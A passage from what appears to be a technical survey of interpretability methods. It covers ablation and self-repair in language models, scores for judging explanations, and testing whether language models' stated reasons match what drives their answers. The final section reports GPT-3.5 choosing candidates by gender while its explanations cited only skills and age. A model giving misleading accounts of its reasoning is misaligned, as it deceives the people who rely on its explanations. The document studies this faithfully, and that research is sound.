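Testing pairs can also miss redundant features, because if any one of three features is enough for the output, removing two of them changes nothing. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the joint effect of overwriting a set of components is the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group in the set. Single effects therefore can't predict the effect of removing several components together unless the interactions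 are small.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long discussed the same difficulty. In David Lewis's 1973 account, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard counterexample to neural networks. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the shattering depends on neither throw. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

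Overdetermining features are all active when the network is intact, whereas a preempted feature is idle until the tester removes the one that normally acts first. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the first cause and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup compensates incompletely. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If Billy never misses, the bottle still breaks when either throw is removed, so single removals find neither cause.

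As of 2024, Mueller knew of preemption in large language models but of no clear case of simultaneous overdetermination. Causes in a network usually add up, so removing any one of them has some measurable effect. Saturation may be an exception. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, removing either one barely lowers it. Measuring effects on a continuous scale doesn't help much here, because researchers usually discard components whose effects fall below some threshold.

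### Compensation in language models

Kevin Wang and colleagues found an early case of preemption in GPT-2 small, on the name task, where the model has to pick the right one of two names. They identified three attention heads, called name movers, that help copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads took over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 above the wrong one, and that removing the three name movers changes that margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

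*The Hydra Effect* describes similar behaviour for whole attention layers in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B, tested on 1,209 factual prompts. It compares a layer's direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted word, with the total effect of removing the layer. In most layers the total effect was smaller, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. A later attention layer contributed more after the removal, and late MLP layers that normally lower the predicted word's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing such backups.

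Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on general text, in several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

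Part of this compensation comes from rescaling. Before computing its final scores, a language model divides its activations by a measure of their size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division amplifies whatever remains. For example, if the correct word has a score of 15, a 2% amplification adds about 0.3, which would shrink a drop of 0.5 to 0.2. This can happen without any other head or neuron changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

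Some neurons normally cancel part of an earlier attention head's output. Suppose a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The formula counts the other 0.7x as self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the head's work.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair in general. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with and without the component, so it can't distinguish a later unit that switches on after a loss from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad et al. therefore changed the signal in steps.

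Their models had to judge statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct answer. If a core neuron has the value a on a prompt and a′ on the partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then overwriting the neuron with v gives the dose

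λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Suppose a neuron is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 6. A dose of 0 moves it to the midpoint, 4, where it no longer separates true from false, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, 2.

| What the tester writes | Value | Dose, true statement | Dose, false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 6 or 2 | +1 | +1 |
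| Mean of a balanced dataset | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled value | 6 or 2 | +1 or −1 | −1 or +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zeroing this neuron reverses and doubles the signal for the true statement and doubles it for the false one, so it doesn't remove the signal from either. Mean ablation works well for this pair, but for another pair with the values 5 and 4.5, the same mean of 4 gives a dose of −3 or +3. In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1. Resampling leaves the signal alone or reverses it, depending on which input the tester draws. With all three methods, the dose depends on the data and differs from prompt to prompt.

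The proposed law is that the contribution of a later unit is a constant plus a slope times the dose:

E(λ) = c + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues measure E by replacing the unit's value with its value on the partner prompt at the matching dose and recording how far the margin for the correct answer falls. A positive E means the unit supports the correct answer. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

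A unit with c = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, +1 with the signal removed and +3 with the signal reversed. A tester who compared only the first two states would see the unit's contribution switch from lowering the correct answer's score to raising it, and might conclude that the unit had taken over from the core, even though it follows the same formula in all three states.

A counterweight can also look like an idle backup. One neuron in Mistral-7B has a fitted constant of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes about 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 with the signal removed. It looks idle in the intact model only because its opposition to the core almost exactly cancels the support it gives for other reasons.

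### How far the dose law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units that come after the core in four models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used the weights alone to select units that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. They counted 68 as following the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. However, they counted a unit if its slope was reliably different from zero, which doesn't test whether the response is a straight line.

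To test whether responses were linear, each unit was fitted with a line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama) of the variation at these new doses. Interpolating between neighbouring measured points predicted the new values even better, so the true responses curve slightly. This is good evidence against a sharp switch in the average response. But each value is an average over hundreds of prompts, so a unit that switched on at a different dose for each prompt could still have an average that looks like a line.

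The best-known examples also change less than the unit with c = 1. The constant is negative in the neuron that the paper features for each model, so removing the signal only weakens the neuron's opposition to the correct answer. The neuron begins to support the correct answer only when the signal is partly or fully reversed, or more than fully reversed in Qwen.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach met the criteria, and all seven had negative slopes. The strongest slope, −0.886, was for a head that earlier researchers had identified as suppressing the predicted name. The next strongest, −0.127, was for a backup head. Two other backup heads had slopes indistinguishable from zero, so the law explains little of what they do.

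Ahmad and colleagues limit their claim. Their main experiments cover one task and one position in the text. The response is linear only for doses between −1 and +1, and levels off at stronger doses. The results don't rule out a unit that is insensitive to the core in the intact model and activates only after an ablation. They found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. This doesn't contradict the estimate of around 30%, because their swaps don't shrink the activations as deletion does.

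*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) provides evidence that suppression and backup can respond to different things. When it removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text in Pythia-410M, one after another, suppression by other heads fell almost to zero, as the dose account predicts, while backup heads contributed more. It then hid the retrieval heads' direct output from selected later heads but left the rest of the network intact. Suppression again weakened, but the backup heads hardly responded. The backup heads therefore don't seem to react simply to the missing direct input, though they could still respond in proportion to a signal that reaches them indirectly.

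A later component may contribute more after an ablation because it normally counteracts the removed component's output and now has less to counteract, so the increase doesn't prove that it is a backup. The amount of apparent repair also depends on how much of that output the replacement value happens to supply. A small total effect is still poor evidence that the removed component was doing nothing.

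### Finding what single removals miss

The check that takes the least compute is to measure direct effects, which requires one run for all components. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. But this check misses components that work through later ones. In Chinchilla 7B, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Direct effects also include output that a later layer always cancels.

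A tester with paired prompts can both remove a feature from the original run and restore it in the altered run, which only doubles the number of runs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that removal finds every part of an "and" but can miss parts of an "or", while restoring does the reverse. The two methods can rank components very differently. For heads in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a correlation between the two rankings of 0.919 when the paired prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when the prompts differed more. Restoring can't reveal a fully dormant backup, because the restored value comes from a run in which the backup was idle.

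To find such a backup, the tester has to remove the component it replaces. Gong and colleagues remove a known set of components and measure how much the effect of every other component grows:

growth = size of effect with the set removed − size of effect with the set present

For the name task, this takes two runs for each of the 141 remaining heads, plus two shared runs. The method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94.1% of the time, while the best attribution method that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time. Removing other sets of three heads, with similar damage, brought the first figure down to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

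The method needs a known set to start from, so it can't find two overdetermining features if the tester suspects neither. It can also miss counterweights, because a unit whose contribution goes from −1 to +1 has an effect of the same size before and after, so its measured growth is zero. Larger removals aren't always more damaging. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that overwriting all 144 heads in GPT-2 small hurt performance on the name task less than overwriting just the 26 heads of the known circuit. Joint removal also takes the network further from its normal states, so its effect should be compared with that of removing random sets of the same size.

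Testing every pair requires no starting set, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so it makes sense to begin with pairs that an explanation treats as independent. Some of these pairs will be independent. For example, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examined one connection between heads in the name circuit and found that the effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

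Testing a range of doses shows whether a later unit responds gradually or switches on abruptly. It requires matched prompts, a known core and several runs for every unit. Doses between +1 and −1 are the most useful because they keep the core between two values it takes naturally.

Shapley values average a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features, which guarantees that a redundant feature gets some credit. When either A or B is enough, removing A has an effect of 0 if B is present and 1 if B is absent, for an average of 0.5. When both are needed, the effects are 1 and 0, and the average is again 0.5. The average can't distinguish a redundant feature from one that works only in combination with another. With 144 heads there are about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so the tester also has to use a random sample. Shapley values give every subset size the same total weight, so about half of the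 sampled runs will be missing more than half the heads.

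## Scoring an explanation against measured effects

After removing or changing features and recording the effects, a tester has to judge how well the explanation matches them. The right scoring method depends on what the explanation claims. Naming a few words implies that the output depends on them, ranking all the words implies that higher-ranked words have larger effects, and describing a mechanism implies a particular output for each intervention.

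### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most widely used scores for explanations that name words come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Let f(x) be the model's probability for the class it predicts on the full text x, and let e be the words that the explanation names. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

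sufficiency = f(x) − f(e alone)

Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.90 on a full review, 0.30 without the words the explanation names, and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the classifier relies on the words, and low sufficiency, because the words alone are nearly enough to produce the original confidence.

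Some papers redefine sufficiency because it is confusing for a low score to be good. In the same example, sufficiency is −0.05 under the definition in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) and 0.95 under the definition in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020). Figures calculated with different formulas are not directly comparable.

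Raw scores also depend on what the model predicts when it has no information. If the classifier's confidence on an empty text is 0.20, removing every word lowers its confidence by 0.70, which Carton and colleagues call the null difference. They use it to put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86, and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.05/0.70 = 0.93. If the confidence on an empty text were 0.84, the null difference would be only 0.06, and normalised sufficiency would fall to 1 − 0.05/0.06 = 0.17, because keeping only the named words would be hardly better than keeping no words.

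One model for detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" by default, so an explanation that named no words had an unnormalised sufficiency of 0.971 out of 1 for a harmless comment.

Normalising helps, but comparing explanations of different models is still risky. Carton and colleagues scored the evidence that people had marked in six datasets. In five of them, this evidence was less sufficient for RoBERTa, their most accurate model overall, than for much simpler classifiers. RoBERTa may use more of the text, so its lower scores don't make the marked words a worse explanation of the task.

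### Deletion curves

A ranking of all the words has no natural cut-off, so the tester removes them one at a time, starting with the most important, and plots the output after each step. A good ranking makes this deletion curve fall quickly. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, define comprehensiveness for a text of L words as the average drop along the curve:

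κ = [1/(L + 1)] × Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top l words)], for l from 0 to L

κ equals f(x) minus the average height of the curve. Suppose the output for a four-word text starts at 0.90 and becomes 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 as words are removed one at a time. The average height is 0.37, so κ is 0.53. If removing the words in the opposite order gives 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20, κ is 0.17. Even the reversed ranking gets a positive score, because every ranking ends with an empty text. A ranking's κ therefore needs to be compared with that of a random ranking.

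An insertion curve shows the model's output as features are added to an empty input, starting with the most important, so a good ranking makes the curve rise quickly. Researchers often report the area under each curve, where a smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one is better for insertion.

Much of a full deletion curve is measured on inputs missing most of their words, which are the least like real text. Hase and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging comprehensiveness over texts with 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words removed, and sufficiency over texts that keep only those percentages.

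### Comparing claimed and measured effects

If an explanation gives each feature a number, the tester can also measure every feature's effect separately and compare the two lists. Spearman's rank correlation does this using only the order:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's claimed and measured rank. The formula assumes no ties. Suppose an explanation ranks four words 1, 2, 3, 4 and their measured effects rank them 1, 3, 2, 4. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect match gives 1, and a random order gives 0 on average.

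Rank correlation does not account for the size of a mistake. Wrongly swapping two features next to each other in the ranking lowers the score by the same amount whether their effects are 0.011 and 0.010 or 0.6 and 0.1. When an explanation predicts effects in the same units as the output, a distance between predicted and measured effects, such as the one in CEBaB, is more informative.

The comparison can also be circular. Occlusion, a simple attribution method, removes each word separately and scores the word's importance by the change in output. Zhou and Shah point out that the rank correlation between these scores and the measured single-word effects is always 1, because the two are the same numbers.

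Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) give a less circular example in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They ran sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 small and used a sparse autoencoder to split its layer-7 activations into 32,768 features. They trained two probes to predict sentiment from these features, one linear and one a small neural network, and explained the probes with SHAP and other methods. Then they changed features inside GPT-2 and measured its next-word score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful".

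An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so passing them through it changes the model's output even if nobody edits a feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore used the unedited reconstruction as their baseline. Suppose the score difference is 1.0 in the original model, 0.7 after reconstruction and 0.6 after reconstruction without one feature. The feature's effect is then −0.1. Comparing with the original model would have given −0.4, because it would have included the −0.3 caused by reconstruction error. Their method still measures the effect in a reconstructed network, as the 2023 impact method did.

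The table gives rank correlations over 116 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effects by increasing each feature at the last position in the sentence.

| Probe | Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
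| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the values 0.256, 0.410, 0.279 and 0.278 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the neural network, the three attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

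The low correlations are weaker evidence against SHAP itself, because SHAP explained the probes while the interventions tested GPT-2. SHAP could describe a probe perfectly and still fail to predict the interventions' effects if GPT-2 uses different features from the probe.

The signed SHAP results are also hard to trust because Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged them over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is proportional to the feature's distance from its average, so the positive and negative values should nearly cancel, leaving a sign that depends mostly on chance. This would explain why the plain weights predicted direction better.

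SHAP values for individual sentences avoid this cancellation. For the linear probe, their average correlation with the size of the effects was 0.414, against −0.269 for the averaged values. But many features were inactive in any given sentence, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Among active features only, the correlation was 0.202 for the individual values and 0.285 for the averaged values, so the advantage disappeared. The individual values did better on signed effects among active features, but still correlated only weakly, at 0.144 against −0.311.

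Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. After they added a sentiment clause, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. After they deleted a sentiment word, it did so only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

### Scoring a whole mechanism

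An explanation of a mechanism also describes steps between input and output. Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, and that certain activations hold the intermediate sum. The tester runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies those activations from the second run into the first. If the claim is correct, the intermediate sum is now 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

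Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the prediction. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes it as

F = 1 − E[Z]

where Z is 1 if the outputs of the network and the proposed mechanism disagree and 0 if they agree. The figures for successful swaps in the experiments with distributed alignment search are scores of this kind.

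High accuracy can be misleading if the claimed mechanism predicts that most swaps won't change the output. If it predicts the original answer for 80% of swaps, a network whose output doesn't depend on the swapped activations can score 80%. The tester should report accuracy separately for the swaps that the mechanism predicts will change the output.

The score also depends on how much the tester swaps. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping those that varied most, and used the smaller network as the proposed mechanism. The two networks agreed on 99.0% of trials when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and on 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Each figure describes a different set of interventions, so neither is the smaller network's true fidelity.

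Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests whether a model's output stays the same when the explanation implies that it should. If a review classifier uses only the presence of "superb", replacing its activations on one review with those from any other should not affect its performance, as long as both reviews contain the word or both lack it. If the classifier also uses "moving", these replacements will usually lower its performance.

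One possible score is the share of performance that remains after scrubbing. If accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 80% after scrubbing and 50% after replacing everything at random, the share is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75. This score is an average, so it can hide changes that cancel out.

### Random, matched and cross-task controls

A random explanation shows how much damage random removals do, and it can also expose a faulty score. Zhou and Shah tested insertion rank correlation, which is high if the output rises steadily as the tester restores words from least to most important. Random rankings scored 0.599, better than every real method, so Zhou and Shah rejected the measure.

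For components, the random set should match the circuit in type as well as number, because removing an MLP block usually does more damage than removing an attention head. Li and Subramani build this control into their definition of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without the matched set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

Suppose accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 70% after removing the matched set of random components and 40% after removing the circuit. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 50 points, but removing the matched set also lowers it by 20. Necessity is (70 − 40)/90 = 0.33.

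Li and Subramani tested circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used an attribution method to select the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They then set these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They ran this procedure with each of two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated it with individual neurons in place of heads and blocks.

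At the level of heads and blocks, necessity was clearly positive for five of the six tasks, all except Boolean logic, so the circuits for those five passed by the usual standard. Li and Subramani then tested each task with the other tasks' circuits removed. Their specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other five.

| Parts of the circuit | Attribution method | Share of each prompt's selection in the task circuit (median) | Specificity gap |
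|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The small gaps for heads and blocks suggest that much of each circuit consists of components the model needs for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt, so these circuits don't describe a consistent way of doing the task.

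The circuit found also depends on the attribution method. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

The component results call for caution for two reasons. First, a specificity gap can be small because both removals destroy the model's accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 0% whichever circuit the tester removes, the gap is 0 even if the circuits have different roles. Reporting the accuracy drops and trying smaller removals would help rule this out. Second, the random control is hard to match in the two Gemma models, where MLP blocks make up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Those models have only 26 such blocks, so there may be too few left outside a circuit to form a comparable set.

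Even so, the cross-task control seems worth adding to any claim about how a model does a particular task, because a comparison with random components can show that a circuit matters but not that it matters specifically for that task.

### Sampling uncertainty

Most scores are averages over a sample of inputs and interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

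margin = √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

With n = 1,000 independent trials and δ = 0.05, the margin is ±0.043. A margin of ±0.01 requires about 18,400 trials.

This formula assumes that the tester chose n in advance and is estimating one score. Someone who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reports the best one has had 144 chances to get a high score by luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by 144, which widens the margin at n = 1,000 to ±0.066.

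Testers also tend to check results as they come in and stop when the score looks good. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* allows for this with confidence sequences, intervals that all hold at once with the stated probability, however often the tester looks. The simplest version gives the nth check an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²), and these allowances add up to δ. At n = 1,000 the margin is ±0.095, more than twice as wide as before.

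A second version gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It assigns an imaginary gambler to each possible value of the true average. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value before every trial. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that its gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore rule out any value whose gambler has reached $20. In Asiaee's experiments, this version usually reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

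Testers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, but this biases a simple average. Suppose 90% of the swaps in the target distribution are type A and fail 2% of the time, while 10% are type B and fail 40% of the time. The true failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 5.8%. A tester who draws half of the trials from the target distribution and uses type B for the other half tests 45% type A and 55% type B, and observes a failure rate of 22.9%.

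Asiaee corrects this by weighting each trial by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the sampling method. Type A gets a weight of 0.9/0.45 = 2 and type B a weight of 0.1/0.55 = 0.18, which brings the expected average back to 5.8%. If the tester chooses a share α of the trials adaptively and draws the rest from the target distribution, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This limit makes it possible to put a guaranteed margin of error on the weighted average, although in the simpler version the margin grows with the largest possible weight.

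Adaptive sampling needed more trials than ordinary random sampling in Asiaee's comparison. Random sampling needed a median of 88 trials over five runs to show that a poor mechanism had a fidelity below 0.70, while two adaptive methods needed 118 and 201. Random sampling needed 1,217 trials to show that a better mechanism had a fidelity above 0.90, while the adaptive methods needed 3,800 and 1,708. The weights are useful mainly because they let a tester look for failures without distorting the final score.

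Asiaee also scored circuits for the name task by restoring each circuit's heads in a run with altered names and measuring how much of GPT-2's normal preference for the right name returned. A circuit with 3 heads recovered 96.4% and one with 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The method requires scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee counts any recovery below 0 as 0 and any above 1 as 1. This adjustment can change the conclusion. If a component's recovery is 0.5 on half the inputs and −0.5 on the rest, its average is 0 before the adjustment and 0.25 after it.

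As Asiaee acknowledges, a narrow interval doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. The interval also applies only to the inputs and interventions that the tester sampled from.

### Explanations tuned to the score

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure how good an explanation is, it seems natural to search for the explanation with the best scores. Zhou and Shah did this with a beam search, which tries each word as the most important, keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings, tries each remaining word in second place, and continues until it has ranked every word. They compared it with standard methods on a RoBERTa model that classifies film reviews, using averages over the full deletion and insertion curves.

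| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search took about as long as LIME, and a version that kept only one partial ranking still beat LIME while taking less than a tenth of the time. Hase and colleagues tested an even cruder search, which picks the best of many random sets of words. When every method was limited to the same number of model runs, typically 1,000, this search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

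A search might find words that happen to score well in a few strange, partly deleted texts. Zhou and Shah tested for this in several ways. Deleting words in the order they ranked them also changed the model's decision with the fewest deletions, and their rankings still scored best when random noise reordered many of the words. These tests still involve deleting words from the same texts, so they aren't very independent of the original score.

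Zhou and Shah ran a stronger check on models for which the right answer was known. They assigned labels to reviews at random, then added or replaced words so that only those changes predicted the label. When they inserted single words such as "terrible", the beam search found them every time. When they replaced common words throughout the text, it was right 54% to 60% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% for SHAP. The results showed no sign of severe overfitting, but the method with the best scores wasn't always the most accurate.

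Hsia and colleagues raised the scores without changing the explanations. They added a detector to a classifier, much as Slack and colleagues had done to fool LIME and SHAP. The original classifier still handles complete texts. If the input contains only the words from an explanation, the model returns a confidence of 1 for the original class, and if those words are missing, it returns 0. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one method's explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, while predictions for complete reviews stayed the same. With the detector, even random explanations scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that LIME's explanations scored on the unmodified classifier.

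This is a serious problem for a public leaderboard where entrants supply both the model and the explanations. It matters less to someone testing explanations of a fixed model that nobody built to cheat.

Using a separate model to score explanations doesn't solve the problem either. EVAL-X, a method that Neil Jethani and colleagues proposed, trains an evaluator on texts with words removed at random and checks whether it can recover the label from the explanation alone. Hsia and colleagues picked the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted class. The evaluator's accuracy on those words was 83.7%, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews to pass. But they chose the words without looking at how the classifier used them, so the score showed only that the words were typical of the label.

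Chowdhury and colleagues made a similar argument about images. They built importance maps by hiding random regions and averaging the change in the output. For one image classifier, these maps had a deletion area of 0.088 and an insertion area of 0.844, compared with 0.174 and 0.687 for GradCAM, a popular gradient-based method. Many of the maps looked like meaningless blotches, so Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that the scores can't be trusted without human judgement. This doesn't quite follow, since the maps could be faithful to the classifier without looking plausible to people. But the result does show that a method based on hiding pixels has an advantage in a test that hides pixels.

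Hsia and colleagues conclude that these scores are unsuitable as benchmarks, while Zhou and Shah recommend using the search to produce explanations. These positions are compatible because a search on a fixed model can find words with large effects, but the score it optimised is no longer evidence that the search is better than other methods.

The evidence then has to come from interventions that the search didn't use. Repeating the same deletion won't help, because a classifier without randomness returns the same output each time. If a search picked "superb" by deleting words, the tester could replace it with "decent", or check whether the explanation predicts the effect of removing a new combination of words. Using several scores also makes tuning harder if they fail in different ways, because a method can optimise several deletion scores at once, as the beam search did with comprehensiveness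 and sufficiency.

### What to report

A reader should be able to find the following in any report of an intervention test:

1. The inputs, the interventions and the replacement values, and how the tester sampled them.
2. The formula for each score and whether higher or lower is better.
3. The output for the intact model and for an empty input, so that readers can normalise the scores. If the test uses a reconstruction, the report should also give the output of the unedited reconstruction.
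4. The size of the explanation, and whether the tester used separate inputs to find it and to score it.
5. The effect of removing random features of the same number and type and, for a claim about one task, the effect of removing other tasks' components. The raw drops should appear alongside any ratio or difference.
6. At least one score for removing the named features and one for keeping only those features, with the size and direction of effects reported separately.
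7. The number of trials, the stopping rule and a confidence interval. If the tester compared many candidates, the interval should allow for that, and if the sampling was adaptive, the report should describe the weights.
8. Whether the explanation method used the score, or the same kind of intervention, to choose its features. If so, the report should give the number of model runs it used and the results on interventions it didn't use.
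9. Examples where the explanation predicted the wrong effect.

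## Testing the reasons a language model gives

A tester can check the reasons a language model gives for its answer by changing what those reasons name. In *Walk the Talk?*, Katie Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, it preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations usually cited skills and age, but never gender.

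### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Matton and colleagues turned this kind of check into a general procedure, with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as an assistant:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and sorts them into broad categories.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question several times, each time removing one concept or changing its value.
3. The model under test answers the original and every rewritten question 50 times, with an explanation each time.
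4. The tester estimates how much each concept affects the answers.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations of the original question and records how often they present each concept as a reason.
6. The tester correlates the effects with the citation rates.

The effect of a change is Σ q log(q/p), where p and q are an answer's probabilities before and after the change, and the sum runs over the possible answers. Sridhar and colleagues used the same formula for bias. If a concept has several alternative values, its effect is the average of the effects of changing to each one.

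Here is an example with invented figures. A model reads about a patient and answers "heart attack" in 60% of runs.

| What the tester changes | "Heart attack" | Change | Effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 55% | 5 points | 0.005 | 100% |
| Patient's sex | 35% | 25 points | 0.127 | 0% |
| Day of the visit | 60% | 0 points | 0 | 0% |

A doctor who read the explanations would think the symptoms had determined the answer, but the patient's sex affects it five times as much. The faithfulness score here is −0.47. It is the Pearson correlation between the last two columns, so it depends on the sizes of the effects as well as their order.

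Fifty runs are too few to measure a 5-point change on one question, since a share of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points. Matton and colleagues therefore estimate all the effects together in a Bayesian hierarchical model. For each answer y, compared with a baseline answer b,

ln[P(y)/P(b)] = α + βI

where I is 1 for the rewritten question and 0 for the original. The coefficients β for all concepts in one category come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a shared spread. If gender matters in many questions, the estimated spread is wide and the model accepts large gender effects. If gender rarely matters, the spread is narrow and chance differences shrink towards zero. The mean is zero because gender might favour the first candidate in one question and the second in another. A similar model pools the correlations across questions.

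They tested three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the faithfulness scores with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

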